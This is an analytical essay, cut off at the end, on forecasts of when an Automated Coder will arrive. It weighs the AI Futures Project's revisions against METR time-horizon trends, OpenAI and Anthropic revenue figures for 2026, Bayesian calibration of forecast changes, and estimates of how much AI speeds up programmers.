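Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that he thinks AC requires from three years to one, citing the "impressiveness of Opus 4.6". METR can measure the doubling time but not this requirement, and opinions about the requirement vary widely. In December, Lifland estimated it at about 125 years. A commenter on the forum version of the December post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, thought that both 3 years and 125 were "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research taste became the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years. Another commenter was mostly comfortable with a very long requirement because it would allow for tacit knowledge, which engineers never write down.

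If Opus 4.6 did more of an engineer's job than Kokotajlo expected from a model with its horizon, then AC probably requires a shorter horizon than he had thought, and he had good reason to lower his estimate. But if it impressed him because it could do longer tasks, he had already counted that in the doubling time, and lowering the required horizon too would count it twice. His brief explanation is compatible with either.

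A simplified case illustrates the effect of the two changes. Suppose the 80% horizon is now one hour and a working year is 2,048 hours. Reaching a one-year horizon then takes 11 doublings, and reaching a three-year horizon takes about 1.6 more (log₂ 3).

| Doubling time | Months to a 3-year horizon | Months to a 1-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 69 | 60.5 |
| 4.5 months | 57 | 49.5 |
| 4 months | 50 | 44 |

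Kokotajlo's two changes bring AC forward by 25 months here. The shorter doubling time accounts for 19 of them and the lower requirement for the other 6. If the requirement changes first, the split is closer to 16 months from the doubling time and 9 from the requirement. The requirement matters even less on a superexponential trend. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, the wait falls from 40 months to 27, and the lower requirement saves only two or three months.

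Lifland's revision also suggests that the lower requirement mattered less than the shorter doubling time. The group reports no cut in his requirement, and he shortened his doubling time by less than Kokotajlo did, yet his median moved at least as far. His forecast had many more doublings left, so a given cut in doubling time moved his date further.

The doubling time also involves judgement, because the forecaster has to decide how long it will last. If the horizon doubles every four months for one more year and then goes back to doubling every seven, a one-year horizon is 68 months away, almost exactly as far as a three-year horizon was under the old 5.5-month assumption. The forecast would then barely move earlier, even though the 4-month figure was correct when Kokotajlo adopted it.

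In April, AC and TED-AI both moved about a year and a half earlier, although faster progress would normally bring TED-AI forward by more than AC. This is probably because the model uses time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute AC requires. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth of effective compute at roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, each doubling of the horizon takes 2.9 times as much effective compute if the doubling time is 5.5 months, and 2.2 times as much if it is 4 months. So when Kokotajlo enters a shorter doubling time, the model lowers the effective compute needed for AC but doesn't change the current growth of effective compute. AC arrives sooner, and the later stages start sooner but don't necessarily go much faster.

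### Claude Code's revenue as supporting evidence

The April update also notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by early February, nine months after its release. Anthropic's total revenue had kept growing tenfold a year, reaching the $10 billion range. The AI Futures Project took this as a sign that coding agents had become much more useful and popular, perhaps an even bigger shift than the one in METR's results. But it did not list revenue among the reasons for the change in its dates, and its model had no revenue input until August.

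In December, Kokotajlo had said that he would treat AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and revenue only doubling or doing worse as evidence for longer ones. This commitment was useful because he made it before seeing the figures, but two months of sales were not enough to show how much revenue would grow over the year. The group also had not published a forecast for Claude Code to compare with the $2.5 billion.

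The sales reduce one doubt about METR's results, that models might be getting better at test tasks without becoming more useful to programmers. Customers were paying a great deal for Claude Code, so it was probably useful. But the sales partly reflect the same coding ability that METR had measured, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had already revised their forecasts to account for it.

The team also cited the 65% pace from their grading of *AI 2027*, which pointed to AC in 2028, and some company researchers' expectation that AI research would be automated even sooner than the team predicted. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good argument against it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in favour. That is correct, but these researchers had been saying so for some time, so the December forecast should already have included most of the effect.

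### Does changing direction show poor calibration?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. AC will arrive at most once, so nobody can check these forecasts that way. But people can check whether the revisions look like those of someone who uses evidence properly. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule may revise a probability often and may reverse earlier revisions, but the revisions won't be predictably up or down on average.

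On this test, a long run of revisions in one direction is more suspicious than a reversal. Lifland's AGI median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five moving to an earlier date would have been 1 in 32. He has said he badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks in 2022. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. He seems to have been slow to react for several years, though one history chosen after the fact can't prove it.

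Some predictable movement is correct, because forecasts of this kind should drift slowly later when there is no other news. In December 2025, Kokotajlo put about 9% on things "going crazy" by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen and he learns nothing else, he should remove that 9% and rescale the rest to total 100%. His new median would be the date that used to be his 54.5th percentile.

Kokotajlo also wrote in December that he had private information and expected his next update to be towards shorter timelines, which it was. Expecting to move earlier is a reason to have moved already, unless a move in the other direction is less likely but would be larger. Suppose he gave AC a 50% chance by some date and thought the coming information had an 80% chance of raising this to 55% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 30%. The average is still 50%, so he would be right to stay there. But he mentioned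 no such possibility, so he probably should have made part of the update in December.

A forecaster can also check whether a revision is too large. In December, Lifland put 10% on AC by mid-2027 and 50% by mid-2032, which implies very roughly 34% by mid-2030. In April he put 50% on AC by mid-2030. His odds about doubled, which requires new evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about two. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the squared changes in a probability *p*, added up until the answer is known, should average *p*(1 − *p*). Starting from 34%, that allows about nine changes as large as April's. One such change isn't a problem, but if Lifland moved that far in every quarterly update until mid-2030, about seventeen times in all, his forecasts would be too volatile.

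The December revision is harder to defend, because finding a bug provides no new evidence about AI. The group had published dates that depended on a mistake, and its forecasters could only have guarded against it by allowing for mistakes in general, as Lifland had. They still need to do this, because small changes to the new model can move its output by years. Kokotajlo found in December that replacing his superexponential trend with a plain exponential delayed AC by five years, to 2034, and that also assuming a four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030.

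Because the inputs are so uncertain, the median changes easily, while the early part of the distribution can be much steadier. Lifland's median for AC moved two and a half years earlier between December and August, but the date by which he gave it a 10% chance of arriving stayed at about the middle of 2027, so someone preparing for an early arrival had little reason to change plans.

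## Revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI revenue had passed Kokotajlo's test of fourfold growth for the year. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of the year to about $131 billion at the end of October. But revenue can also quadruple for reasons that don't bring an Automated Coder closer.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, combines the two companies' revenue because Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and was overtaking it, which inflates Anthropic's own growth. The first four rows of the table come from that analysis. The last row adds Anthropic's run rate of about $81 billion on 31 October (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*) to about $50 billion for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure comes from *OpenAI Trails Internal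 Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times. The article gives $50 billion for the end of November and roughly the same for two months earlier.

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since previous row, as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7x |
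| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5x |
| End of October 2026 | About $131 billion | 2.4x to 2.9x |

The last growth rate is a range because the August total combines a July figure for Anthropic with an August one for OpenAI.

You and Bye write that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. They would have expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger, so they found the growth in 2025 surprising and the acceleration in 2026 "simply astonishing".

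### Run rates and booked revenue

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplying monthly subscription income by 12, and adding the results, according to a Reuters Breakingviews article that Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI's measure is similar. Neither company has to follow an accounting standard for its run rate, so it helps to compare the figure with booked revenue.

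Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, lists booked revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*. The run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, about twice the revenue for the year. Some press reports have confused the two. Quartz (2026), for example, wrote that Anthropic had posted $10 billion in annual revenue for 2025.

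Quarterly figures are a better check, because four times a quarter's revenue should lie between the run rates at the start and end of that quarter. The quarterly figures in the table are calculated from the half-year total in the filing and the totals in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), which covers the November amendment. The run rates for December, May and July are from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*.

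| Quarter | Booked revenue | Times four | Growth on previous quarter | Reported run rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $8.2 billion | 1.5x | $9 billion at the end |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | 2.3x | $9 billion at the start, over $27 billion at the end |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | 2.4x | $47 billion in May |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | 1.5x | Over $65 billion in late July, $71 billion at the end |

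Anthropic's run rates appear accurate here, with no visible inflation from annualizing an unusually good month. Nobody can yet check OpenAI's run rates this way because it filed its prospectus confidentially.

### Gross and net sales

The two companies' run rates are not directly comparable because they count sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer buys access to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the fee as a cost, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives.

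Anthropic counts revenue before subtracting fees to sales partners, which matters more now that it sells more through cloud companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Fees to the cloud companies and other sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than in the first half of 2025. Subtracting them would reduce Anthropic's revenue for the half-year from $16.3 billion to at most $13.6 billion, about a sixth less, but its growth would be similar. In the first half of 2025, all its sales, marketing and partnership costs came to only $120 million, so the fees were at most that. Net revenue therefore grew by a factor of 12 or 13, compared with 14 for gross revenue.

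The same issue may have caused a much larger error about OpenAI. In late September 2026, several outlets put its annualised revenue at around $70 billion. Documents that OpenAI shared with its backers then put it close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure counted partnership sales gross, to make OpenAI easier to compare with Anthropic. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* instead says that investors knew of a $40 billion run rate in August and applied to it the 70% revenue growth that OpenAI had reported to them. That gives $68 billion, but 70% growth that ended at $50 billion would have started from about $29 billion.

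If CNBC's source was right, OpenAI, at $68 billion, was nearly level with Anthropic, at $71 billion, on a gross basis at the end of September. If the investors simply made a mistake, Anthropic was well ahead. The combined run rate would have grown six- to elevenfold a year since August with OpenAI at $70 billion, but only about two- to threefold with OpenAI at $50 billion. Anyone who revised a forecast based on the first report would have thought growth was holding up or accelerating when it had slowed sharply.

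### What the companies had predicted

Anthropic mostly beat its own projections in 2026, and OpenAI ended the year behind its own.

| Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in 2025: run rate of about $26 billion in 2026 | Over $27 billion by the end of March, $81 billion by the end of October |
| Amodei, December 2025: Anthropic's revenue may well pass OpenAI's within a year | Over $65 billion in late July, when OpenAI was at about $40 billion |
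| Anthropic, by June 2026: run rate above $50 billion by the end of July | Over $65 billion |
| OpenAI, internal outlook for Q4 2026: a little over $60 billion | $50 billion at the end of November |

The $26 billion projection is from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic overtaking OpenAI was "maybe even the most likely world". The $50 billion projection is from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It was not very ambitious, since Anthropic had already passed $47 billion in May. The OpenAI outlook is calculated from the Wall Street Journal's report that November's figure was nearly 20% below that outlook.

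In May 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80x in the first quarter. This means that they roughly tripled in three months. Growth then slowed, and Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold over the first ten months of 2026. If it added another $10 billion in both November and December, as it did in October, growth for the year would be about elevenfold. Anthropic's planners would then have been close to right about 2026 as a whole but wrong about how early in the year the growth would come.

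The tenfold plan is also hard to reconcile with the $26 billion, because tenfold growth from $9 billion would be $90 billion. Perhaps Anthropic gave investors a number it was confident of beating and bought enough computing power for much higher sales. A forecaster who compares sales with the $26 billion will conclude that they were triple what Anthropic expected, while one who compares them with the tenfold plan will see a small surprise over the year.

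### Slower growth after the spring

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after 144% in the second, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). This was a steep drop, but 47% is still very fast, and it is almost exactly the growth rate of the last quarter of 2025, before two exceptional quarters.

Lower prices explain little of the drop. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back raises growth to 52%.

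A shortage of computing power could have held back sales. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the prospectus describes customer demand as exceeding available compute. But the totals in the filing and its amendment imply that Anthropic's compute costs grew faster than sales, from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.8 billion in the third. Some of this was expensive short-term capacity, and research may have used much of the rest, so a shortage is still possible.

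In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz put more weight on the products. Users had disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expected Opus 5.5, released in late September, to revive growth. Anthropic's run rate then rose by $10 billion in October, compared with about $6 billion in August and September combined. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and stalled after GPT-6.2 disappointed customers.

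A good quarter for one company may only mean that it has the better model at the moment. Combining the two companies' revenue removes most of this effect, and the combined growth rate still fell to less than half of what it had been between January and August. But three months is a short period, and You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts behind such comparisons are uncertain.

### One growth spurt or many

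You and Bye describe two ways to interpret the acceleration. In one, coding agents became good enough for a large new group of customers around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Sales jumped as those customers signed up, and growth will now slow. Adoption of a new product usually follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

OpenAI's revenue growth has already slowed once after a burst. The company took in about $28 million in 2022, when GPT-3 was a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought it to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Anthropic's quarterly revenue followed a similar pattern, with two quarters of faster growth and then a return to the earlier rate. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut their spending at any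 time, as *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* points out. If coding set off the burst, growth should slow once most software companies have coding agents.

Alternatively, AI revenue might not level off as revenue from earlier technologies did, because each improvement in capability opens another market. A series of S-curves can keep total growth high indefinitely if each new curve is larger than the last and begins before the last one flattens. After ChatGPT's spurt, growth slowed to a tripling, and then coding agents opened another market. You and Bye suggest that the next thresholds could be large projects or white-collar work outside coding.

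Revenue grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, so people who expected saturation have also been wrong so far. Growth will probably be faster still for 2026 as a whole, despite the slow autumn. If Anthropic adds $10 billion in each of the last two months and OpenAI stays at $50 billion, the combined run rate will end the year at about $151 billion, five times its level at the start.

OpenAI's stalled sales with GPT-6.2 could mean that the market is saturating and a new model no longer guarantees new sales, or that customers saw too little improvement and sales will pick up again with the next real advance.

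### Progress and diffusion

Which of the two is right depends on how much of the growth comes from better models and how much from existing ability reaching more users. Suppose that today's models could earn some maximum amount if everyone who would benefit from them used them fully. Revenue is then:

*revenue = maximum revenue at present capability × share of that maximum reached so far*

Suppose revenue quadruples in a year. If the models stayed the same and revenue rose from 5% to 20% of the maximum, all the growth came from diffusion, and revenue can grow only another fivefold before it reaches the maximum. If instead the maximum quadrupled and revenue's share of it stayed at 5%, all the growth came from progress. Revenue could then grow another twentyfold even if models never improved again, and further if they did. Both cases produce the same revenue figures, but only growth through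 diffusion brings revenue closer to saturation, because progress raises the maximum.

It could take years to tell the difference from revenue alone. The first two rows below assume no further progress and a fixed maximum revenue. The ratio of revenue already earned to revenue still available quadruples each year, as on an S-shaped logistic curve. All numbers except the starting point are invented.

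| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of $400 billion | $100 billion | $229 billion | $337 billion | $382 billion |
| Maximum of $1 trillion | $100 billion | $308 billion | $640 billion | $877 billion |
| No maximum, revenue triples yearly | $100 billion | $300 billion | $900 billion | $2,700 billion |

A combined run rate of $300 billion in August 2027 would rule out the scenario with a $400 billion maximum, but not the one with a $1 trillion maximum in which AI had stopped improving a year earlier. You and Bye similarly think that if revenue passes $300 billion by then and benchmark scores are still rising, further diffusion will eventually make AI a trillion-dollar industry, even if its capabilities stop improving at that point.

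Customer data help only a little in explaining Anthropic's revenue growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the previous twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before, while total revenue grew about thirteenfold. If the retention and revenue growth figures cover the same period and customers, about 70% of current revenue comes from those who were already customers a year earlier.

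This shows that Anthropic was not growing mainly by finding new buyers. But a firm could spend nine times as much because nine times as many of its staff use Claude, which is diffusion inside the firm, or because Claude can now do work it couldn't do before. It would be more useful to know what share of customers' spending goes to tasks that the previous year's models failed at. If that share is high, most of the revenue growth comes from AI progress.

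Benchmarks measure progress separately from revenue. You and Bye describe AI progress as steady, but steady progress can still cause a sudden rise in revenue once it makes a product worth buying. This probably explains part of the jump in coding agent sales, so that jump doesn't show that AI is improving any faster.

### Six more triplings

Two companies with $100 billion in revenue between them are still small compared with the world economy, which is very roughly a thousand times as large. If revenue triples every year, the time it takes to catch up is:

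*years = log(1,000) ÷ log(3) ≈ 6.3*

The same calculation by You and Bye, which they call very naive, gives about six years. The result depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. Starting from October's $131 billion shortens the wait by three months, while doubling every year instead of tripling lengthens it to ten years. At the 7.5x rate of early 2026, the wait would be less than three and a half years.

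By this calculation, revenue growth must slow within about six years unless AI transforms the economy. Each further year in which revenue triples shortens that period by a year and rules out some of the less dramatic outcomes.

Revenue growth so far can't show whether revenue will level off or keep growing without limit, because a gradual slowdown changes the outcome completely. Suppose revenue triples in the first year, grows 2.3x in the second and 1.9x in the third, with each year's growth three-quarters as large as the last on a logarithmic scale. Revenue would eventually level off at about $8 trillion, less than a tenth of the world economy, but for the first year or two this path would be hard to distinguish from one with no limit.

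Even a run rate of $100 trillion would not mean AI produced everything in the economy. Gross domestic product counts only the value each firm adds, while revenue includes what a firm pays its suppliers, so total revenue across the economy far exceeds GDP. The extrapolation is even weaker evidence of when AI will reach a milestone such as the Automated Coder. Forecasting that date requires a link between revenue and capability, such as the one the AI Futures Project added to its methods in August 2026.

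### Revenue as a cause of progress

You and Bye also describe a feedback loop in which better AI earns more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and compute produces better AI. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said that its revenue and compute grew closely together. Both roughly tripled in 2025, with computing capacity rising from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts and annualised revenue from $6 billion to over $20 billion, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. But OpenAI also needs compute to serve its customers, so these figures don't show how much revenue growth led to better models.

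Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, while its spending on compute grew less than fourfold. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier. Revenue does feed back into research, but spending on research compute grew much more slowly than sales.

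One reason is that Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the sales surge of early 2026 will pay for compute that mostly arrives between the spring and autumn of 2027. It can get some sooner on short-term contracts, at a considerably higher price. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had signed commitments of $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its compute costs in the first nine months of 2026 were about $19 billion.

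Most of the money for this comes from investors rather than directly from customers. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, more than twice its revenue for the twelve months to September. Revenue matters mainly because companies can use it to persuade investors to provide much larger sums.

The effect on a forecast date is easy to overestimate. If effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, a one-off doubling of training compute is equivalent to about three and a half months of progress. Most of the extra compute would arrive too late to bring Kokotajlo's November 2027 median for AC forward by even that much. The extra compute matters more for Lifland's median, which is about two years later. But forecasters whose compute projections already include the data centres that the companies have ordered would count the same growth twice if they added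 more because sales were good.

The loop can also weaken. OpenAI has signed up for about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, and it recently had to reduce the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it sought. Anthropic's five largest compute deals by stated amount would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity is delivered, more than its revenue run rate in October. If sales stop growing, much of the compute will still arrive, because many of the contracts can't be cancelled. AI progress would then slow a year or more after revenue did, and a forecaster who waited for benchmark results to reflect the revenue slowdown might not see the effect until 2028.

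## Using revenue and coding speed-ups to date the automation of coding

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. Its model had previously relied on METR's time horizons alone. All three are used only to estimate how much effective compute AC requires, and the model then projects when a company will have that much.

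The group wanted alternatives because forecasters disagree widely about what time horizon AC requires and whether the doublings will speed up. In the METR research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa pointed out that changing the one parameter that controls how the doublings speed up could move AC from 2028 to 2049. He argued that even rough estimates of uplift would give a much narrower range.

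### The revenue anchor

The group relates the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer to the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points:

*revenue = R₀ × 10^((ECI − ECI₀)/15)*

Here R₀ and ECI₀ are the present values, about $65 billion and 161 in August 2026. The forecaster guesses the leading company's revenue when AC arrives, and the formula gives the corresponding ECI score. Suppose, for illustration, that the guess is $650 billion. That is ten times the present revenue, so the formula gives an ECI score of 176 for AC. The frontier was gaining 15 points a year, so AC would arrive in August 2027.

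Fitting revenue to capability instead of time makes the forecast date depend on the speed of AI progress. If data centre construction slows and the frontier gains only 10 points a year, the same 15 points take 18 months. If AI speeds up its own development and the frontier gains 20 points a year, they take nine months. A curve fitted to time would give August 2027 in every case.

Anthropic's revenue had grown about 10x a year for several years, but the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the current growth rate are only 5x to 7x, because the group expects growth to slow soon. The 10x rate also partly reflects Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. The revenue of whichever company was leading rose from $6 billion at the end of 2024 to $65 billion in late July 2026, or about 4.5x a year. The two companies' combined revenue grew 5x to 6x a year over the same period.

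The table gives the wait from August 2026 for three growth rates, assuming that the ECI keeps rising at its present pace.

| Revenue growth | AC at $650 billion | AC at $1.3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10x a year | 12 months | 16 months |
| 7x a year | 14 months | 18 months |
| 5x a year | 17 months | 22 months |

Doubling the threshold delays AC by only four or five months, because revenue is growing so fast. But the right threshold could easily be several times higher or lower. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update suggested watching for when AI coding revenue is about to pass the combined income of all software engineers. Assuming, in round numbers, 30 million engineers earning an average of $40,000, that income would be $1.2 trillion. However, this threshold is for coding revenue across all companies, while the anchor uses one company's total revenue.

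The group acknowledges that revenue may not be an exponential function of the ECI, even if companies' profit margins and use of computing power stay the same. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post pointed out that competition could hold revenue down while capability keeps rising, so AC would arrive before revenue reached the threshold. Another trusted revenue least of the three anchors, saying that much of it came from corporate pilot projects and compute commitments financed by suppliers, and that it could keep rising even if capability did not improve. Compute commitments are mostly a cost for OpenAI and Anthropic, not revenue, but the point about pilots is fair because customers can end them.

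After the autumn slowdown, Anthropic's run rate was well below where even the group's reduced growth rate of 6x a year would have put it, which was above $100 billion by the end of October. If the autumn rate of about 2.4x a year lasted, the run rate would not reach $650 billion until early 2029.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

The group prefers the uplift anchor. Its simplest version has three inputs, which are uplift now, the time that uplift minus one takes to double, and the uplift at which AC arrives:

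*months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))*

Kokotajlo's median estimates in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are an uplift of 2x now and 20x at AC, with uplift minus one doubling every 5 months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028. The table changes one of these estimates at a time.

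| Input changed | Months to AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift at AC 10x | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift at AC 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The required uplift affects the date less than the other two inputs do. Raising it from 10x to 32x delays the date by nine months, while the estimates of present uplift, from 1.04x to 4x, give dates more than two and a half years apart.

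Kwa's model gives one reason why uplift minus one might grow exponentially. If AI can do a share *f* of the tasks almost instantly, people spend all their time on the rest, and work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. The uplift is 2x at *f* = 50% and 20x at 95%. Subtracting one leaves *f*/(1 − *f*), the odds that AI can do a given task. Kwa assumes that *f* follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies these odds by the same factor. Uplift minus one therefore grows exponentially if effective compute does.

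Kwa's own estimates imply slower doublings than Kokotajlo's. He estimates that computing power grows 2.6x a year and software efficiency 5x, so effective compute grows 13x. Combined with his range for how readily capability turns into automation, this gives a doubling time of 5 to 14 months, which puts Kokotajlo's 5 months at the fast end. A doubling time of nine months, near the middle, would put AC in late 2029.

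The two men are describing slightly different things, because Kwa's *f* covers all AI research and development, and coding may be easier to automate than the rest. His model reaches 99% automation, which corresponds to an uplift of 100x, in about 2032. Reaching 100x takes 2.4 more doublings than reaching 20x.

In the AI Futures Project's full model, the curve for automated coding tasks levels off slightly above 100%, so AI can do every coding task at some finite level of capability. The doublings therefore get shorter as AC approaches. This shortening matters less for uplift than for time horizons, because fewer doublings remain. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, 4.25 doublings starting at 5 months take 18 months instead of 21. In the earlier time-horizon example, which had eleven doublings, the same assumption shortened the estimate by 17 months.

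The full model also has no fixed uplift for AC. The forecaster enters the present uplift, how fast it is growing, and how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, which determines whether a few hard tasks remain unautomated long after AI can do most of the work. The model then calculates how capable AI must be before a company would prefer having only AI to only human engineers. According to a reader who quoted the model's website, Kokotajlo's median on this anchor was October 2027, seven months earlier than in the simple version.

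### From speed-up to replacement

In the same discussion, a commenter objected to the whole approach because a speed-up multiplies what programmers produce, and a company with no programmers would have nothing to multiply. The commenter asked how a speed-up could show that a company was ready to fire all its programmers. Someone replied that AI was gradually taking over coding work and would continue until it did all of it, so the speed-up was a reasonable measure of how close it had come. The commenter answered that a programmer who plans a component and has AI build it is still different from a manager who just asks AI for a change to the product.

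This objection is decisive in Kwa's model, where AI never automates everything. At 20x, people still do 5% of the tasks, and if those tasks are essential, a company that fires its engineers produces nothing. The AI Futures Project avoids this objection by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every task, including some that it does badly. Under that assumption, 20x is a guess at what people and AI can achieve together when AI alone becomes as useful as people alone. The full model gives 32x in the median case. Kokotajlo chose a lower number because a company can do without its engineers even while AI is still less efficient than they are at some tasks.

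Nobody has observed a company at that point. Present uplift mostly reflects the tasks that AI took over first, so forecasters can't use it to tell how long the last few will take. The commenter thought the threshold could be wrong in either direction. Managers might start going straight to AI well before 32x, or the best programmers might far exceed 32x while managers still needed them. If the required uplift were 100x, Kokotajlo's other inputs would give AC in May 2029, a year later than before.

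### How much AI speeds up programmers now

Kokotajlo took 1.04x as something like a lower bound on current uplift. That figure comes from a trial in which METR (2026) asked 57 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Ten had taken part in METR's earlier trial, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI. This time their tasks took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2x. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, an uplift of 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include the possibility of no speed-up, and the interval for the returning developers extends up to about 1.6x.

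METR thinks these results are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The trial also began in August 2025 and studied open-source developers, so it could not measure the uplift inside an AI company a year later, which the anchor requires.

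Surveys give higher numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable their work was because of AI, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x depending on the wording. When it asked about speed instead, the median was 3x. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might spend an hour building a dashboard that would have taken a week by hand, but it may not be worth a week's work. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for AI research, and suspects that employees in Anthropic's surveys report something more like speed.

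Even the answers about value may be too high. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10x or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain.

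Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to try to avoid relying on people's opinions. It had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, a contributor's changes for the day added up to more than 24 hours of work on 8% of active days, compared with 2% a year earlier. This fourfold increase doesn't mean that uplift has quadrupled, because a modest rise in everybody's output can push many more days over a high threshold. Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

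An April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff gave a high estimate, with a geometric mean of 4x. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI made research staff as a whole 1.7x as productive, which would suggest a higher figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo's 2x is a reasonable compromise but still a guess. The true figure could be 1.5x, which would put AC five months later, or 3x, which would put it five months earlier.

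### How fast uplift is growing

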